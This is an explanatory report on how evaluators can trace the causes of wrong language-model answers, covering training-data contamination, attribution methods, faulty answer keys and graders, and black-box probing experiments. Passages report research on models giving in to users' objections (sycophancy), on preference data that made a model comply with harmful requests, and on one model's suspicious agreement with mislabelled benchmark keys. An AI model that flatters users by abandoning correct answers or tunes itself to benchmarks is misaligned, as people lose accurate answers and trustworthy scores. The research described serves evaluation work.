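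Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's later training data and a 1% sample of its much larger pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. To find paraphrases as well as copies, they compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. They then used a language model to check whether the closest matches to each test item were duplicates.

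Every problem in MBPP had semantic duplicates in the training data, as did 76% of the Codeforces problems checked. The judge missed some duplicates that people had identified, so there are probably more than it found. At least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, were in the data word for word. Ai2 had reported Olmo 3's results on ZebraLogic and has since fixed the error.

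Ai2 had tried to filter test questions out of its training data. Such filters usually look for shared strings of words, so they catch very few paraphrases. When Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced the filters that several developers have described, the best one removed 6.5% of the semantic duplicates. A company can therefore truthfully say that it filtered out a benchmark even if its training data still overlaps heavily with it.

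Even rare duplicates of test items in the training data may raise a model's score. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training items were semantic duplicates. When they trained small models further on data with that proportion of MuSR duplicates, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points on MuSR items that had no duplicates in the data. The effect could be different for a large model during full training.

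A search of the training data can also rule out recall of particular test items. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models can recognise a story character's false belief. Its test stories did not appear in OLMo 2's training data, so the model could not have memorised them, although it had probably read similar ones.

Outsiders evaluating closed models depend on what companies publish about their training data. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that only 9 of 30 developers gave enough information to judge train-test overlap. Four had released their training data, and five had published an analysis of the overlap. The overlap a company reports will depend on how it searched, whether it publishes the analysis by choice or because a law requires it.

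### Tracing an answer with OLMoTrace

Open data can also help explain an answer. OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), a tool built at Ai2, finds passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in the model's training data. For the largest OLMo 2 model, this means searching 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents.

The tool can find a phrase quickly because it uses an index of every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows each position. Comparing the phrase with the text at the middle of the index rules out half of the positions, and each further comparison halves what is left, so about 42 comparisons are enough for 4.6 trillion positions.

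The tool finds the longest matching passages in the answer and keeps those made up of the least common words, about one passage for every 20 tokens. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by relevance to the whole conversation. The process took 4.5 seconds on average for an answer of 458 tokens.

In one example, an OLMo model stated that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. OLMoTrace found documents with the same words, and users could follow a link to the original web page to judge whether it was reliable.

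The tool can miss the true source if the model changed the wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on 7-token snippets, but in longer ones the new names broke up the matching passages, and the true source no longer ranked first.

### Which studies needed open data

Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) lists several studies for which Ai2 considers a fully open model essential. They include the work on paraphrased test questions and drug names, a study of demographic bias in medical uses of AI, and research on whether models' knowledge matches their published cutoffs. Ai2 has a stake in this argument, which is more convincing for some parts of these studies than for others.

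The search for paraphrased test questions would have been impossible without the training data. Mo and colleagues needed only ordinary questions to get closed models, including GPT-5 mini, to accept invented drugs. But they needed token probabilities to measure how much a model relied on the ending of a drug's name, and training data to count how often each drug appeared. In a multiple-choice task, Olmo 3 tended to rely more on the endings of rarer drugs' names, but the correlation was weak (−0.21) and does not show that rarity was the cause. Cheng and colleagues estimated effective cutoffs without training data, but used open datasets to find out why those cutoffs differed from the published dates.

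### From a matching passage to a cause

Suppose OLMoTrace finds a page that says the bridge opened in 1931. The page may have caused the error, but the model could also have learned the date elsewhere or guessed it. Liu and colleagues warn users not to assume that the documents OLMoTrace finds caused the answer.

The question is what the model would have answered without the page. Let $P$ be the probability that the model gives to the answer 1931, and $P_{-d}$ the probability that it would give if it had trained on everything except document $d$. The document's influence on the answer is

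$$I(d) = \log P - \log P_{-d}$$

If removing a web page from the training data would halve the probability of the model's wrong answer, the page's influence, measured as the change in log probability, is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If three websites repeat the same mistake, removing any one of them may change the probability very little, even though the three together caused the error.

Nobody can retrain a large model once for every document to measure its effect. Influence functions instead estimate that effect from gradients, which describe how a small change to the model's weights would change its errors. These estimates often identify documents that a text search would never find. According to *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026), influential documents can support an answer without stating the fact in question. Pages about other bridges from 1931 might do this.

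Influence functions still take too much compute to run on trillions of tokens, so researchers run them on samples. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* describes how Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty studied 5.68 million of the 1.26 billion documents in Olmo 3's main training dataset. They estimated which kinds of document most affected the model's answers on four benchmarks. For SocialIQA, a test of social reasoning, literature and other writing about people and their relationships had an unusually large influence.

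They then checked the estimates by training Olmo 3 to "unlearn" the most influential documents in the literature category. Its SocialIQA score fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category. This is better evidence of a cause than a match or an estimate, but unlearning a document is not the same as never having trained on it. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* notes that unlearned behaviour can come back and that unlearning can damage related knowledge.

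Repeating part of the training with different data is a more direct test. The interpretability company Goodfire did this with Olmo's preference training, a late stage in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This training had made Olmo more willing to comply with harmful requests. Ai2 reports that Goodfire traced part of the change to pairs in which the "better" answer complied and the "worse" one discouraged compliance. Goodfire then changed the data and measured whether the problem shrank and whether Olmo kept its other improvements.

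Preference training uses hundreds of thousands of examples, so repeating it takes far less compute than repeating pretraining on trillions of tokens. A wrong year for a bridge more likely comes from pretraining. Testing that in the same way would require correcting the page, repeating at least part of pretraining and asking the model for the year again. Only the company could run this test on a closed model.

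## What it takes to explain a wrong answer

Explaining a wrong answer means identifying something that, if changed, would have made the answer right. For example, a model might date a town's bridge to 1931 instead of 1913 after reading a web page with the digits swapped. The page explains the error only if the model would have answered 1913 without it. The cause could also be a search tool, a setting or a line of the evaluator's own code.

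This definition is too broad. Adding "the bridge opened in 1913" to the prompt would correct the answer whatever had caused the error. A useful explanation identifies what was originally wrong or missing and excludes changes that would only compensate for it.

People often use "explanation" for three different achievements:

- Describing the error, for example "the model swapped the last two digits". This takes only the answer and the correct year.
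- Locating the component at fault, such as the model or the search tool. This usually means changing one component while everything else stays the same.
- Naming the origin in training, such as a particular web page. This takes the training data and often some retraining.

A description of an error can be mistaken for its cause. In Kelly and colleagues' benchmark of easy questions, a language model read failed answers and assigned each a "primary cause", most often visual perception. A second model chose the same label for 84% of the failures it checked, which is good agreement about what the errors look like. But if a model miscounts the coffee mugs in a picture, the company's software may have shrunk the picture before the model received it, or the model may count badly at any image size. Both cases would get the same label even though they need different repairs.

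### Eight causes of one zero

Suppose an evaluator asks about the bridge once. The results file shows the answer 1931, the key says 1913, and the mark is zero. At least eight things could have happened:

| Cause | What happened | What would have changed the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | The bridge did open in 1931, and the author of the key swapped the digits | Correcting the key |
| Faulty grader | The model wrote "1913, well before the tunnel of 1931", and the grading code took the last year it found | Better grading code |
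| Harness fault | The harness cut off the name of the town, so the model answered about another bridge | Sending the whole question |
| Refusal or rerouting | A filter flagged the question, and a weaker model answered it, as happened with Claude Fable 5 | Letting the requested model answer |
| Sampling chance | The model answers 1913 nine times in ten, and this was the tenth | Another draw |
| Missing knowledge | The model never learned the correct date | Training data with the date in it |
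| Knowledge present but not used | The model learned the date but did not recall it for this question | A different wording, or time to reason |
| Reasoning slip | The model worked out 1913 from the start of building, then wrote 1931 | Copying the result correctly |

In the first two rows, the model's answer was right but was marked wrong, so the error to explain is in the marking. The other causes can combine. For example, a model that has learned the date only weakly may assign almost equal probability to 1913 and 1931, and random sampling then determines which one it outputs.

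How common each cause is depends on the test. Kelly and colleagues sorted 5,823 failed attempts and found that 95% were wrong answers, 3% were refusals, 2% ran into the limit on output length and 0.1% were harness errors. These wrong answers still had several of the causes in the table. On average, about half of the shortfall on the strictest measure came from questions that a model failed every time. The rest came from questions that it failed only sometimes, which suggests chance. In 132 failures, a model slipped while carrying out a simple procedure on text, including 42 in which it reached the right result but then gave a different final answer.

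*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, sorts faults by the stage where they arise, from the dataset and prompt to answer extraction and score averaging. It checked 120 pairs of a benchmark and a possible fault, and found the fault in 34.

### When the model was right

Wrong keys and faulty graders may sound like minor nuisances, but on hard questions they can outnumber the model's own mistakes. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review six physics benchmarks. They attributed 308 apparent errors as follows:

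| Source of the apparent error | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty question or answer key | 194 | 63% |
| Faulty grader | 95 | 31% |
| The model | 19 | 6% |

One question asked for the tension in a rope tied around three balls of weight $P$. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered $P/(3\sqrt{6})$, and the answer key gave $\sqrt{6}P/18$. The two are equal, but the grading software gave no credit. Another question asked for the energy of a magnetic system without specifying which of two standard conventions to use, which give energies that differ by a factor of four.

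On four of the six benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. Broken questions are far more common among those than among questions it fails occasionally, so the share of all wrong answers that are the model's fault is probably higher than 6%.

Still, the effect on scores was large. On CritPt, a benchmark of research-level problems, GPT-5.6 Sol's published score was 32.3% on 70 problems. Ansari and colleagues had the model answer 56 of these with the original wording and marked the answers against solutions their own experts had derived. It scored 82.6%. Even if it had failed the other 14 problems, it would have scored 66% on the full set. The official key is private, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap comes from that key, the grader or differences in how the two teams ran the model. Ansari and colleagues mainly suspect the grading.

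Experts who write new questions make mistakes as well. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished physics calculations collected from specialists. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right when it could search the web, but the first marking had counted several more of its answers as wrong. When the specialists rechecked those questions, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the model's answer matched the corrected solution each time.

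If this kind of check covers only the answers marked wrong, it can raise a score but not lower it, because it misses wrong answers that were marked right for matching a faulty key. This is unlikely to matter much here, because the answers were numbers that are hard to match by accident, but it could matter a great deal on multiple-choice questions.

The same test shows why the number of zeros can be a poor guide to the number of faults. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, solved 21 problems with web search and 26 without it. Chandra and colleagues traced most of the difference to a set of linked problems. In the run with web search, the agent made a sign error near the start that carried through the set.

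Wrong answer keys also spread because developers often build new benchmarks from old ones and copy the mistakes (Land, 2026, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*). Land flagged suspicious keys using a statistical model of how different systems do on each question. Of the flagged items, 81% turned out to be mislabelled or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the rest. One model agreed with the mislabelled keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Being good at the task would not easily produce such high agreement with wrong answers, and Land considers it consistent with contamination or with tuning to the benchmark.

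### The argument from identical text

Suppose the evaluator has checked the key and the grader, and the answer really is wrong. There is a simple argument that an outsider still cannot explain it:

1. Different causes can produce the same text.
2. An outsider to a closed model sees only the text.
3. Therefore the text alone does not tell the outsider which cause was at work.

The table of causes supports the first premise. The second is roughly true, although some APIs also return logprobs or a record of which model answered, and that record shows whether the company rerouted a particular request.

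The conclusion follows, but it is weaker than it may look, because it concerns a single piece of text. An evaluator can send thousands of questions and choose each one in light of the earlier answers. Let $P(y \mid x, c)$ be the probability of getting the reply $y$ to the input $x$ if $c$ is the cause. An outsider can tell the causes $c$ and $c'$ apart if some input $x$ that the API accepts makes

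$$P(y \mid x, c) \neq P(y \mid x, c')$$

for some reply $y$, and if the difference is large enough to measure with the requests the evaluator can afford. Repeating the bridge question a hundred times, for example, would show whether 1931 was an unlucky draw.

A model's behaviour alone can reveal some causes of error that seem to lie deep inside it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts that a model never stored from facts it stored but fails to recall this way. From 4 million responses by 13 models, it estimates that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts tested. Many errors that looked like missing knowledge were failures of recall, especially for rare facts and for questions that ask for a fact in reverse. Letting the model reason before answering recovered some of these facts.

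Changing a setting can also separate kinds of error. In *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark built from theoretical physics research, giving models tools cut calculation errors from 123 to 67. Conceptual errors rose from 70 to 75, so a lack of tools did not cause them.

So the reply succeeds against the argument as a general claim. It fails for causes that make the same predictions for every input an outsider can send:

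- Knowledge that is absent and knowledge that no prompt has yet brought out. One correct answer, if it isn't a lucky guess, shows that the knowledge is there. Any number of wrong ones leaves open that the next wording would work.
- A false date that the model learned and a false date that it always makes up. If 1931 is also the model's answer for other obscure bridges, it is probably a habitual guess. If not, both remain possible.
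- The model and a hidden component that is always on. A fixed system prompt and a late stage of training can produce the same tendency, and a user can switch off neither. Michaelov and colleagues see no reliable way around this with closed models.
- One training document and another that contains the same mistake.

The system may also have changed since the error. If the company has retired the model, the evaluator has only the old text, and the original argument applies in full.

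Michaelov and colleagues draw a similar line. They think closed models could in principle support explanations based on behaviour, but only if companies fixed the problems of changing versions, hidden components and restricted information. They rule out explanations of a closed model's internal mechanism altogether.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

A badly chosen set of inputs can make one cause of wrong answers look like another, as a dispute over GPT-4 in 2023 shows. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. One task was to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version got 97.6% right and the June version 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many people took this as proof that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse.

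Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, and they tested the same models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version called almost everything prime, and the June version called almost everything composite. On a test with only primes, the March version would therefore get nearly full marks and the June version almost none, even if neither could tell primes from composites.

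To score only 2.4% in June, the model had to answer "no" very consistently. If it had lost the ability and guessed at random, it would have got about half the answers right.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to the test. GPT-4's accuracy on the mixed set still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, and they continued to report this as a drop in performance. If the March version did as well on the primes as before, its 84.0% overall means it got about 70% of the composites right. This seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who found that the March version called nearly all composites prime.

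The two sets of composites were very different, however. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have a divisor below 30. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded every number with a divisor that small, to prevent shortcuts. The March version could identify 16,450 as even and 9,175 as divisible by 5. When a candidate had no small divisor, it tended to list the divisors to check and then call the number prime without checking them. So it probably had a limited ability to identify composites with small divisors and no real ability to identify the rest.

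It is less clear what happened to that limited ability by June. Both teams found that the June version did not follow the instruction to think step by step. Its replies averaged 3.9 characters, enough for a bare yes or no, compared with 638 in March. Asking for steps had raised the score from 59.6% to 84.0% in March but made almost no difference in June.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability from its behaviour. They argue that capabilities come from the long first stage of training, which companies do not repeat, and that later fine-tuning mostly changes which capabilities the model displays. On this view, the June version could still have spotted easy composites if the right prompt had led it to write out its steps. This is plausible, but it rests on a general account of how companies train models, and fine-tuning can suppress an ability so thoroughly that users never see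 it again. Getting the June version to write out the steps and then counting its correct answers would test the claim directly.

Researchers could take the dispute as far as they did because Chen and colleagues had published their prompts and the models' responses, and OpenAI still offered both versions. But companies eventually withdraw old versions, and Michaelov and colleagues note that both versions of GPT-3.5 from the same study are no longer available.

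### Failures that full access did not explain

The second premise doesn't hold for an open-weight model, since its user can see every internal computation. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this access helps explain ordinary benchmark failures. The tests used small open models, mostly from the Qwen3 family, on four benchmarks covering instruction following, agent tasks, mathematics and programming.

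Their method follows the definition of an explanation closely. For each failure, four language models proposed the first token at which the answer went wrong, and people checked the proposals. The team then looked for a contrast token, a replacement at the same position that would put the answer back on course. The quantity to explain is the difference between the model's raw scores for the two tokens:

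$$\Delta = z_{\text{wrong}} - z_{\text{contrast}}$$

They kept only cases where $\Delta$ was above 1, meaning that the wrong token was at least 2.7 times as likely as the contrast token at a temperature of 1. Finally, they worked backwards through the model's layers and divided $\Delta$ among the input tokens. Tokens with a positive share pushed the model towards the mistake, and those with a negative share pushed it away.

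In one case, the user asked for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without any commas. The smallest model began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then added a comma. The analysis showed that the word "commas" in the instruction did little to discourage this model from writing one, whereas it clearly discouraged a larger model from the same family. The analysis explains the error rather than just describing it, because it identifies which part of the input the smallest model failed to take into account.

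Most failures never got that far:

| Benchmark | Failures collected | Share clean enough to analyse |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 (long agent tasks) | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus (programming) | 270 | 19.6% |

The usual obstacle was the lack of a contrast token, a single replacement token that would have made the answer right. This excluded about two-thirds of all failures on IFEval and GAIA2. Some of these answers may have gone wrong in several places, or the model may have been too weak to finish the task from any starting point.

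Some of the clean cases also remained unexplained. Tan and colleagues examined 57 of them in detail, and in 23 the shares of the input tokens did not help explain the error. Tracing how influence passed from layer to layer explained some of these 23, but not many of the mathematics failures. In one, the model had to continue the decimal expansion of $1.0175^{20}$ after "1.4" and wrote 0 instead of 1. Tan and colleagues think that finding out why would require following the calculation through individual neurons.

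The explanations also depend on people reading coloured maps of the input. Two annotators sorted the cases independently and at first agreed on only 47% to 71% of them, depending on the benchmark. After they discussed the categories, agreement on the programming cases rose to 88%.

A more objective check was to hide the input tokens with the largest shares and see whether the model's output changed. In all 60 cases, this stopped the model from producing the wrong token, and it took fewer than two hidden tokens on average. This is good evidence that the method finds parts of the input that affect the output. It is weaker evidence that the method fully explains the error, because the model can avoid one wrong token and still give a wrong answer.

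Finer methods may well explain more of these failures, and the largest model that Tan and colleagues analysed had only about 8 billion parameters. But their results limit what evaluators can expect to learn if a company releases a model's weights. With the weights, evaluators can locate some faults inside the model that they could not find by questioning it. Even for the comma, though, the analysis does not show what in training led the small model to neglect the instruction.

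## Finding the cause of an error by changing the input

An evaluator who has only API access can still run experiments. The basic experiment is to change one thing in a request, send both versions many times, and compare how often each gets the right answer. Researchers call this black-box probing. Each kind of change tests a different possible cause of the error.

Take an invented case. A law office asks a closed model when a tenant must file an appeal. A housing tribunal's order reached her on 3 March, and the rule allows 21 days, so the deadline is 24 March. The model answers 2 April, which is 30 days. The office first checks its answer key and its grader, which caused most of the apparent errors in the physics audit by Ansari and colleagues. Then it sends three versions of the question 20 times each:

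| Version | Right answers |
|---|---|
| As first asked | 3 of 20 |
| Paraphrased | 4 of 20 |
| With the rule pasted in | 19 of 20 |

The office sends all 60 requests on the same day in mixed order, so if the company changes the served system partway through, the change affects all three versions about equally.

### Asking again

Repeating the request tests whether the error was bad luck. If the model normally answered this question correctly nine times in ten, the chance of three or fewer right answers in 20 would be less than one in a hundred trillion. If it had answered 18 of 20 correctly, the original error would probably have been bad luck. The original answer should not count towards the 20, because the office picked the question for that wrong answer.

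Twenty requests give only a rough rate. If 3 of the 20 answers are right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%. Twenty requests can also easily miss rare errors, since a model that fails 2% of the time has a two-in-three chance of answering all 20 correctly. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) saves requests by using a few answers to each of many prompts to predict which prompts will fail under heavier sampling, then testing the predictions on held-out prompts. Its automated failure labels agreed with a human's on 80% of 200 responses. With that much disagreement, a failure that appears once in fifty tries may well be a grading mistake.

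The three right answers might mean that the model has learned the rule. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that the correct answer to a factual question can be among a model's improbable outputs even when the most probable one is wrong. The right answers might also be guesses, since 21 days is a common legal time limit and a guessing model would sometimes choose it. The 17 wrong answers are more informative. If they all give 2 April, the model is probably applying a 30-day rule, since wild guesses would be more scattered.

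### Changing the wording or the format

Paraphrasing the question tests whether the office's wording caused the model's error. A large improvement would suggest that it did. The rise from 3 right answers to 4 is not evidence of one, but the margin of error on the difference is about 24 percentage points either way, so a modest effect remains possible. If the office sent four paraphrases five times each, and all four right answers came from the same paraphrase, it would be worth sending that one another 20 times.

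The effect of wording seems to depend on the questions. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* compared short factual questions that closely followed a source text with more natural versions of them. It found no significant difference in 104 statistical tests on 13 models, after correcting for the number of tests. But *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, found that GPT-4.1 was notably sensitive to the phrasing of hard science questions.

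The format of a prompt can matter much more. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) asked models to classify legal texts. In one task, which was to decide whether a contract clause contained a promise not to sue, GPT-5.4 answered "yes" for 304 of 308 clauses. Its accuracy was 53.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored above 87%. But with a simpler prompt that left out the worked examples, GPT-5.4 got 143 of 154 cases right on one of these classification tasks. The first prompt had hidden the model's ability, though the experiment doesn't isolate which feature of that prompt was responsible.

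### Deleting parts of the prompt

A prompt often contains more than the question, such as instructions, earlier messages or documents. Deleting these parts one at a time tests whether one of them caused the wrong answers. If the office removes each part in turn and the score stays near 3 of 20, no part caused the errors by itself.

Let $N$ be the full set of $n$ parts and $v(S)$ the probability of the wrong answer when the prompt keeps only the parts in $S$. The leave-one-out score of part $i$ is

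$$L_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

Deleting each of the prompt's $n$ parts in turn takes $n + 1$ versions of the prompt, including the original, but it fails when parts duplicate each other. Suppose the office's prompt had included two letters, A and B, each mentioning a 30-day limit, and that either was enough to mislead the model. The probability of the wrong answer is 0.85 with one or both letters and 0.05 with neither. Deleting only one letter leaves the probability at 0.85, so both letters score zero, although together they caused nearly all the errors.

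Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this by adding the parts one at a time and averaging the effect of each part over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Whichever letter is added first raises the probability by 0.80, and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each a Shapley value of 0.40. *TracLLM* (2025) proves that the relevant texts get a Shapley value above zero whether any one of them is enough to produce the output or all of them are needed.

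A value of 0.40 doesn't distinguish between those two situations, however. If the letters had misled the model only in combination, each would also have scored 0.40. The difference shows up in the interaction between them:

$$I_{AB} = v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\}) + v(\emptyset)$$

This is −0.80 if either letter alone causes the error and +0.80 if the error requires both. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review that says "Her acting never fails to impress". The praise comes from "never" and "fails" together, and separate scores for the two words don't capture that.

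Exact Shapley values need every subset of the parts, which means $2^n$ versions of the prompt. A cheaper option is to delete random sets of parts and fit a linear model to the results:

$$\hat{v}(S) = b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i$$

The weight $w_i$ is then the score of part $i$. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) fits such a model to the log-odds of the original answer and pushes most of the weights to zero, assuming that only a few parts matter. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough for a text of 98 sentences. For the two letters, a linear fit to all four combinations also gives each letter 0.40, so it has the same limitation as Shapley values.

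Kang and colleagues search directly for interactions between parts of the input, assuming that only a few small groups of parts have a large effect. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs only about a tenth as many model calls. When a group of parts matters, its smaller subgroups usually matter too, so the search can build on those.

| Method | Versions needed for about 100 parts | Identifies interactions |
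|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 101 | No |
| Sparse linear model | A few dozen, if few parts matter | No |
| Exact Shapley values | About $10^{30}$ | No, but shares out their effect |
| Search by Kang and colleagues | About 20,000 | Yes |
| Search by Butler and colleagues | About 2,000 | Yes |

These counts assume that one request is enough to get the probability of the answer. Most closed models return only text, so the office would have to send each version perhaps 20 times. The linear model would then need 640 requests, and the search by Kang and colleagues would need 400,000. *llmSHAP* (2025) adds that repeated sampling makes Shapley values steadier, but they may still not add up to the total effect. The method is more practical when the prompt has only a few parts and the answer is a number. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to measure how each piece of information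 in a prompt affects a model's estimate of inflation.

Kang and colleagues also applied their search to an error by GPT-4o mini, an older closed model. They changed the trolley problem, a moral puzzle, so that the runaway trolley was heading away from the five people on the track, and asked whether it was true that "You should not pull the lever". GPT-4o mini wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. Shapley-style scores attributed the error mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley". The search showed that these two words pushed the model towards the error in combination with "pulling" and "lever". This suggests that the familiar wording led GPT-4o mini to answer the original puzzle instead of the changed one. Retelling the story with a runaway cart and a switch would be a good test of this. If the model then answered correctly, the familiar wording probably caused the error.

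### Pairs that differ in one fact

A minimal pair is two prompts that differ only in one fact that should change the answer. Comparing the answers shows whether the model takes that fact into account. The office could replace "housing tribunal" with "county court", where the limit in this invented jurisdiction really is 30 days. Suppose the model answers 2 April, which is now correct, in all 20 requests. Its answers for the two courts are then nearly the same, so it is probably applying the general rule to both. If it gave a different wrong date for the county court, the office could rule out that explanation.

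An edit meant to change one fact can easily change others by accident. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) uses a language model to check that each altered prompt replaces a single value and leaves the rest intact. The model rejects a change from "48" to "48 of her closest friends", for example, because it adds information.

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) used this kind of control to find out why models change their answers when a user objects. They tested eleven closed models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in about 760,000 short conversations. In each, the model had already answered a moral or arithmetic question, the user objected in one line, and the model had to answer again. The matched control was the same conversation without that line.

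The control matters because models sometimes change their answers without any pressure. On some of the arithmetic questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 26% of the time. Without the control, a researcher counting changed answers would have attributed all of them to the user's objection.

Huang and Zhang also found that different kinds of objection have very different effects. The table gives the percentage-point increase over the control on the moral questions.

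| Model | User states the opposite opinion fairly confidently | User mildly disputes the answer without giving an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |

Across ten of the models, the ranking under stated opinions had almost no correlation with the ranking under disputes (−0.01), so "the model gives in to users" is too crude to explain either model's changed answers. The effects were also nearly 40 points larger on questions where the model's answers were divided before the change than on questions where they all agreed. An investigator who tests a suspect line on a question of the second kind may wrongly conclude that the line is harmless.

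### Pasting in the rule

Supplying the missing fact tests whether the model could have answered correctly with the right information. In the deadline case, supplying the rule raises the score from 3 to 19. If the rule made no difference, a gap this large would occur about four times in ten million.

This is strong evidence that the model can read the rule, count the days and give the date in a form that the grader accepts, so a counting error is unlikely to be the main cause. But the result does not show why the model gets the date wrong without the rule, because missing knowledge, failed recall, a false limit in the training data and a hidden instruction all predict a score near 19 once the rule is in the prompt.

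The office should also check that the content of the rule made the difference, and not just the extra text. One control is to paste in an unrelated rule of the same length, which should leave the score near 3. In a similar test, Huang and Zhang found that some models were less likely to abandon an answer if it came with a written justification, but filler of the same length with no argument gave much of the same protection. Another control is to paste in a false rule of 10 days. If the model then answers 13 March, it will follow whatever rule is in the prompt, and the 19 right answers are not evidence of what it had learned.

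Distinguishing facts that a model never learned from facts it fails to recall requires a prompt that helps the model recall a fact without giving the answer away. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* does this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It gives the model the text that leads up to a fact, typically about 100 words, and has the model either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. If more than half of the gradable answers are right in either task, the fact counts as stored. The model then gets ordinary questions about the same fact without that text. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly all the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they answered without reasoning first.

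The office could paste in the tribunal's procedural rules up to the word "within" and see whether the model continues with "21 days". If it usually does, it has probably learned the rule. If it doesn't, it may still have learned the rule, because a different passage might have prompted the right answer. The full test on Wikipedia facts cost about $500 per leading model, but testing a single deadline would cost very little.

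*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) supplies only the first token of the correct answer and lets the model continue. Because even a small hint can give away the answer, the paper also tests the first tokens of wrong answers that are of the same type and about equally likely, as a control. If the model remembers the answer, the correct token should help it more than the wrong ones. The method needs prefill, which some companies no longer offer.

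If pasting in the fact doesn't help, the model may still have lacked it, because models don't always use the information they are given. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) gave models tables in which some real-world facts had been replaced with false ones and asked them to answer from the table. GPT-5.4 mini was as accurate on the altered tables as on the originals when it only had to read one cell. On the hardest questions, its accuracy fell from 77% on the originals to 58% on the altered tables, and in many of the changed answers that people inspected, the explanations relied on real-world knowledge instead of the table. Adding a long document can also lower accuracy. In *GPT-5 Model Corrected GPT-4V's Chart Reading Errors, Not Prompting* (2025), long descriptions of charts nearly always did so on one of the harder sets of chart questions.

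### Splitting the task and changing the settings

Splitting a question into steps tests where the error arises. The office asks separately how many days the tribunal allows, when the count begins, and what date is 21 days after 3 March. Say the model gets the last two right every time but gives the correct number of days in only 4 of 20 answers. The error is then in the first step, which agrees with the result of pasting in the rule. If the model had answered every step correctly, the problem would have been in choosing or combining the steps. Splitting the question also gives the model a hint, though, because asking how many days this tribunal allows suggests that tribunals differ.

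Raising the reasoning effort tests whether the model needed more time to recall the rule or work out the answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* reports that, in models designed to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but not recalled, and only 5–20% of those they had apparently not stored. So if the score had risen to 15 at the highest effort, it would probably have meant that the model had already learned the rule.

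Suppose instead that the model gets only 5 of 20 right. On the same figures, reasoning fails to recover 35–60% of stored facts and 80–95% of facts that are not stored. The failure therefore raises the odds that the model never learned the rule, but by less than a factor of three. The figures also come from Wikipedia facts and may not hold for court deadlines.

Switching a tool off tests whether the tool introduced the error. If the wrong date disappears when the office disables web search, the likely source is a page the search found. If the date stays the same, the error can occur without search. If switching search on fixes the answer, the result is less informative, because search supplies the rule just as pasting it in does. The harness is also worth testing this way, since two memory settings accounted for most of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3.

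### Checking answers against each other

Unlike all these comparisons, metamorphic testing does not require the investigator to know the right answer. T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed it in 1998. According to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), the tester specifies how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a certain way. If two answers violate this relation, at least one of them is wrong.

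For example, if the order arrives a week later, the deadline should also be a week later. The office can test this with hundreds of dates without looking up the correct deadlines. Frequent violations would suggest faulty date arithmetic, while consistent answers would be evidence against it. Another relation is that changing the tenant's name should not change the deadline.

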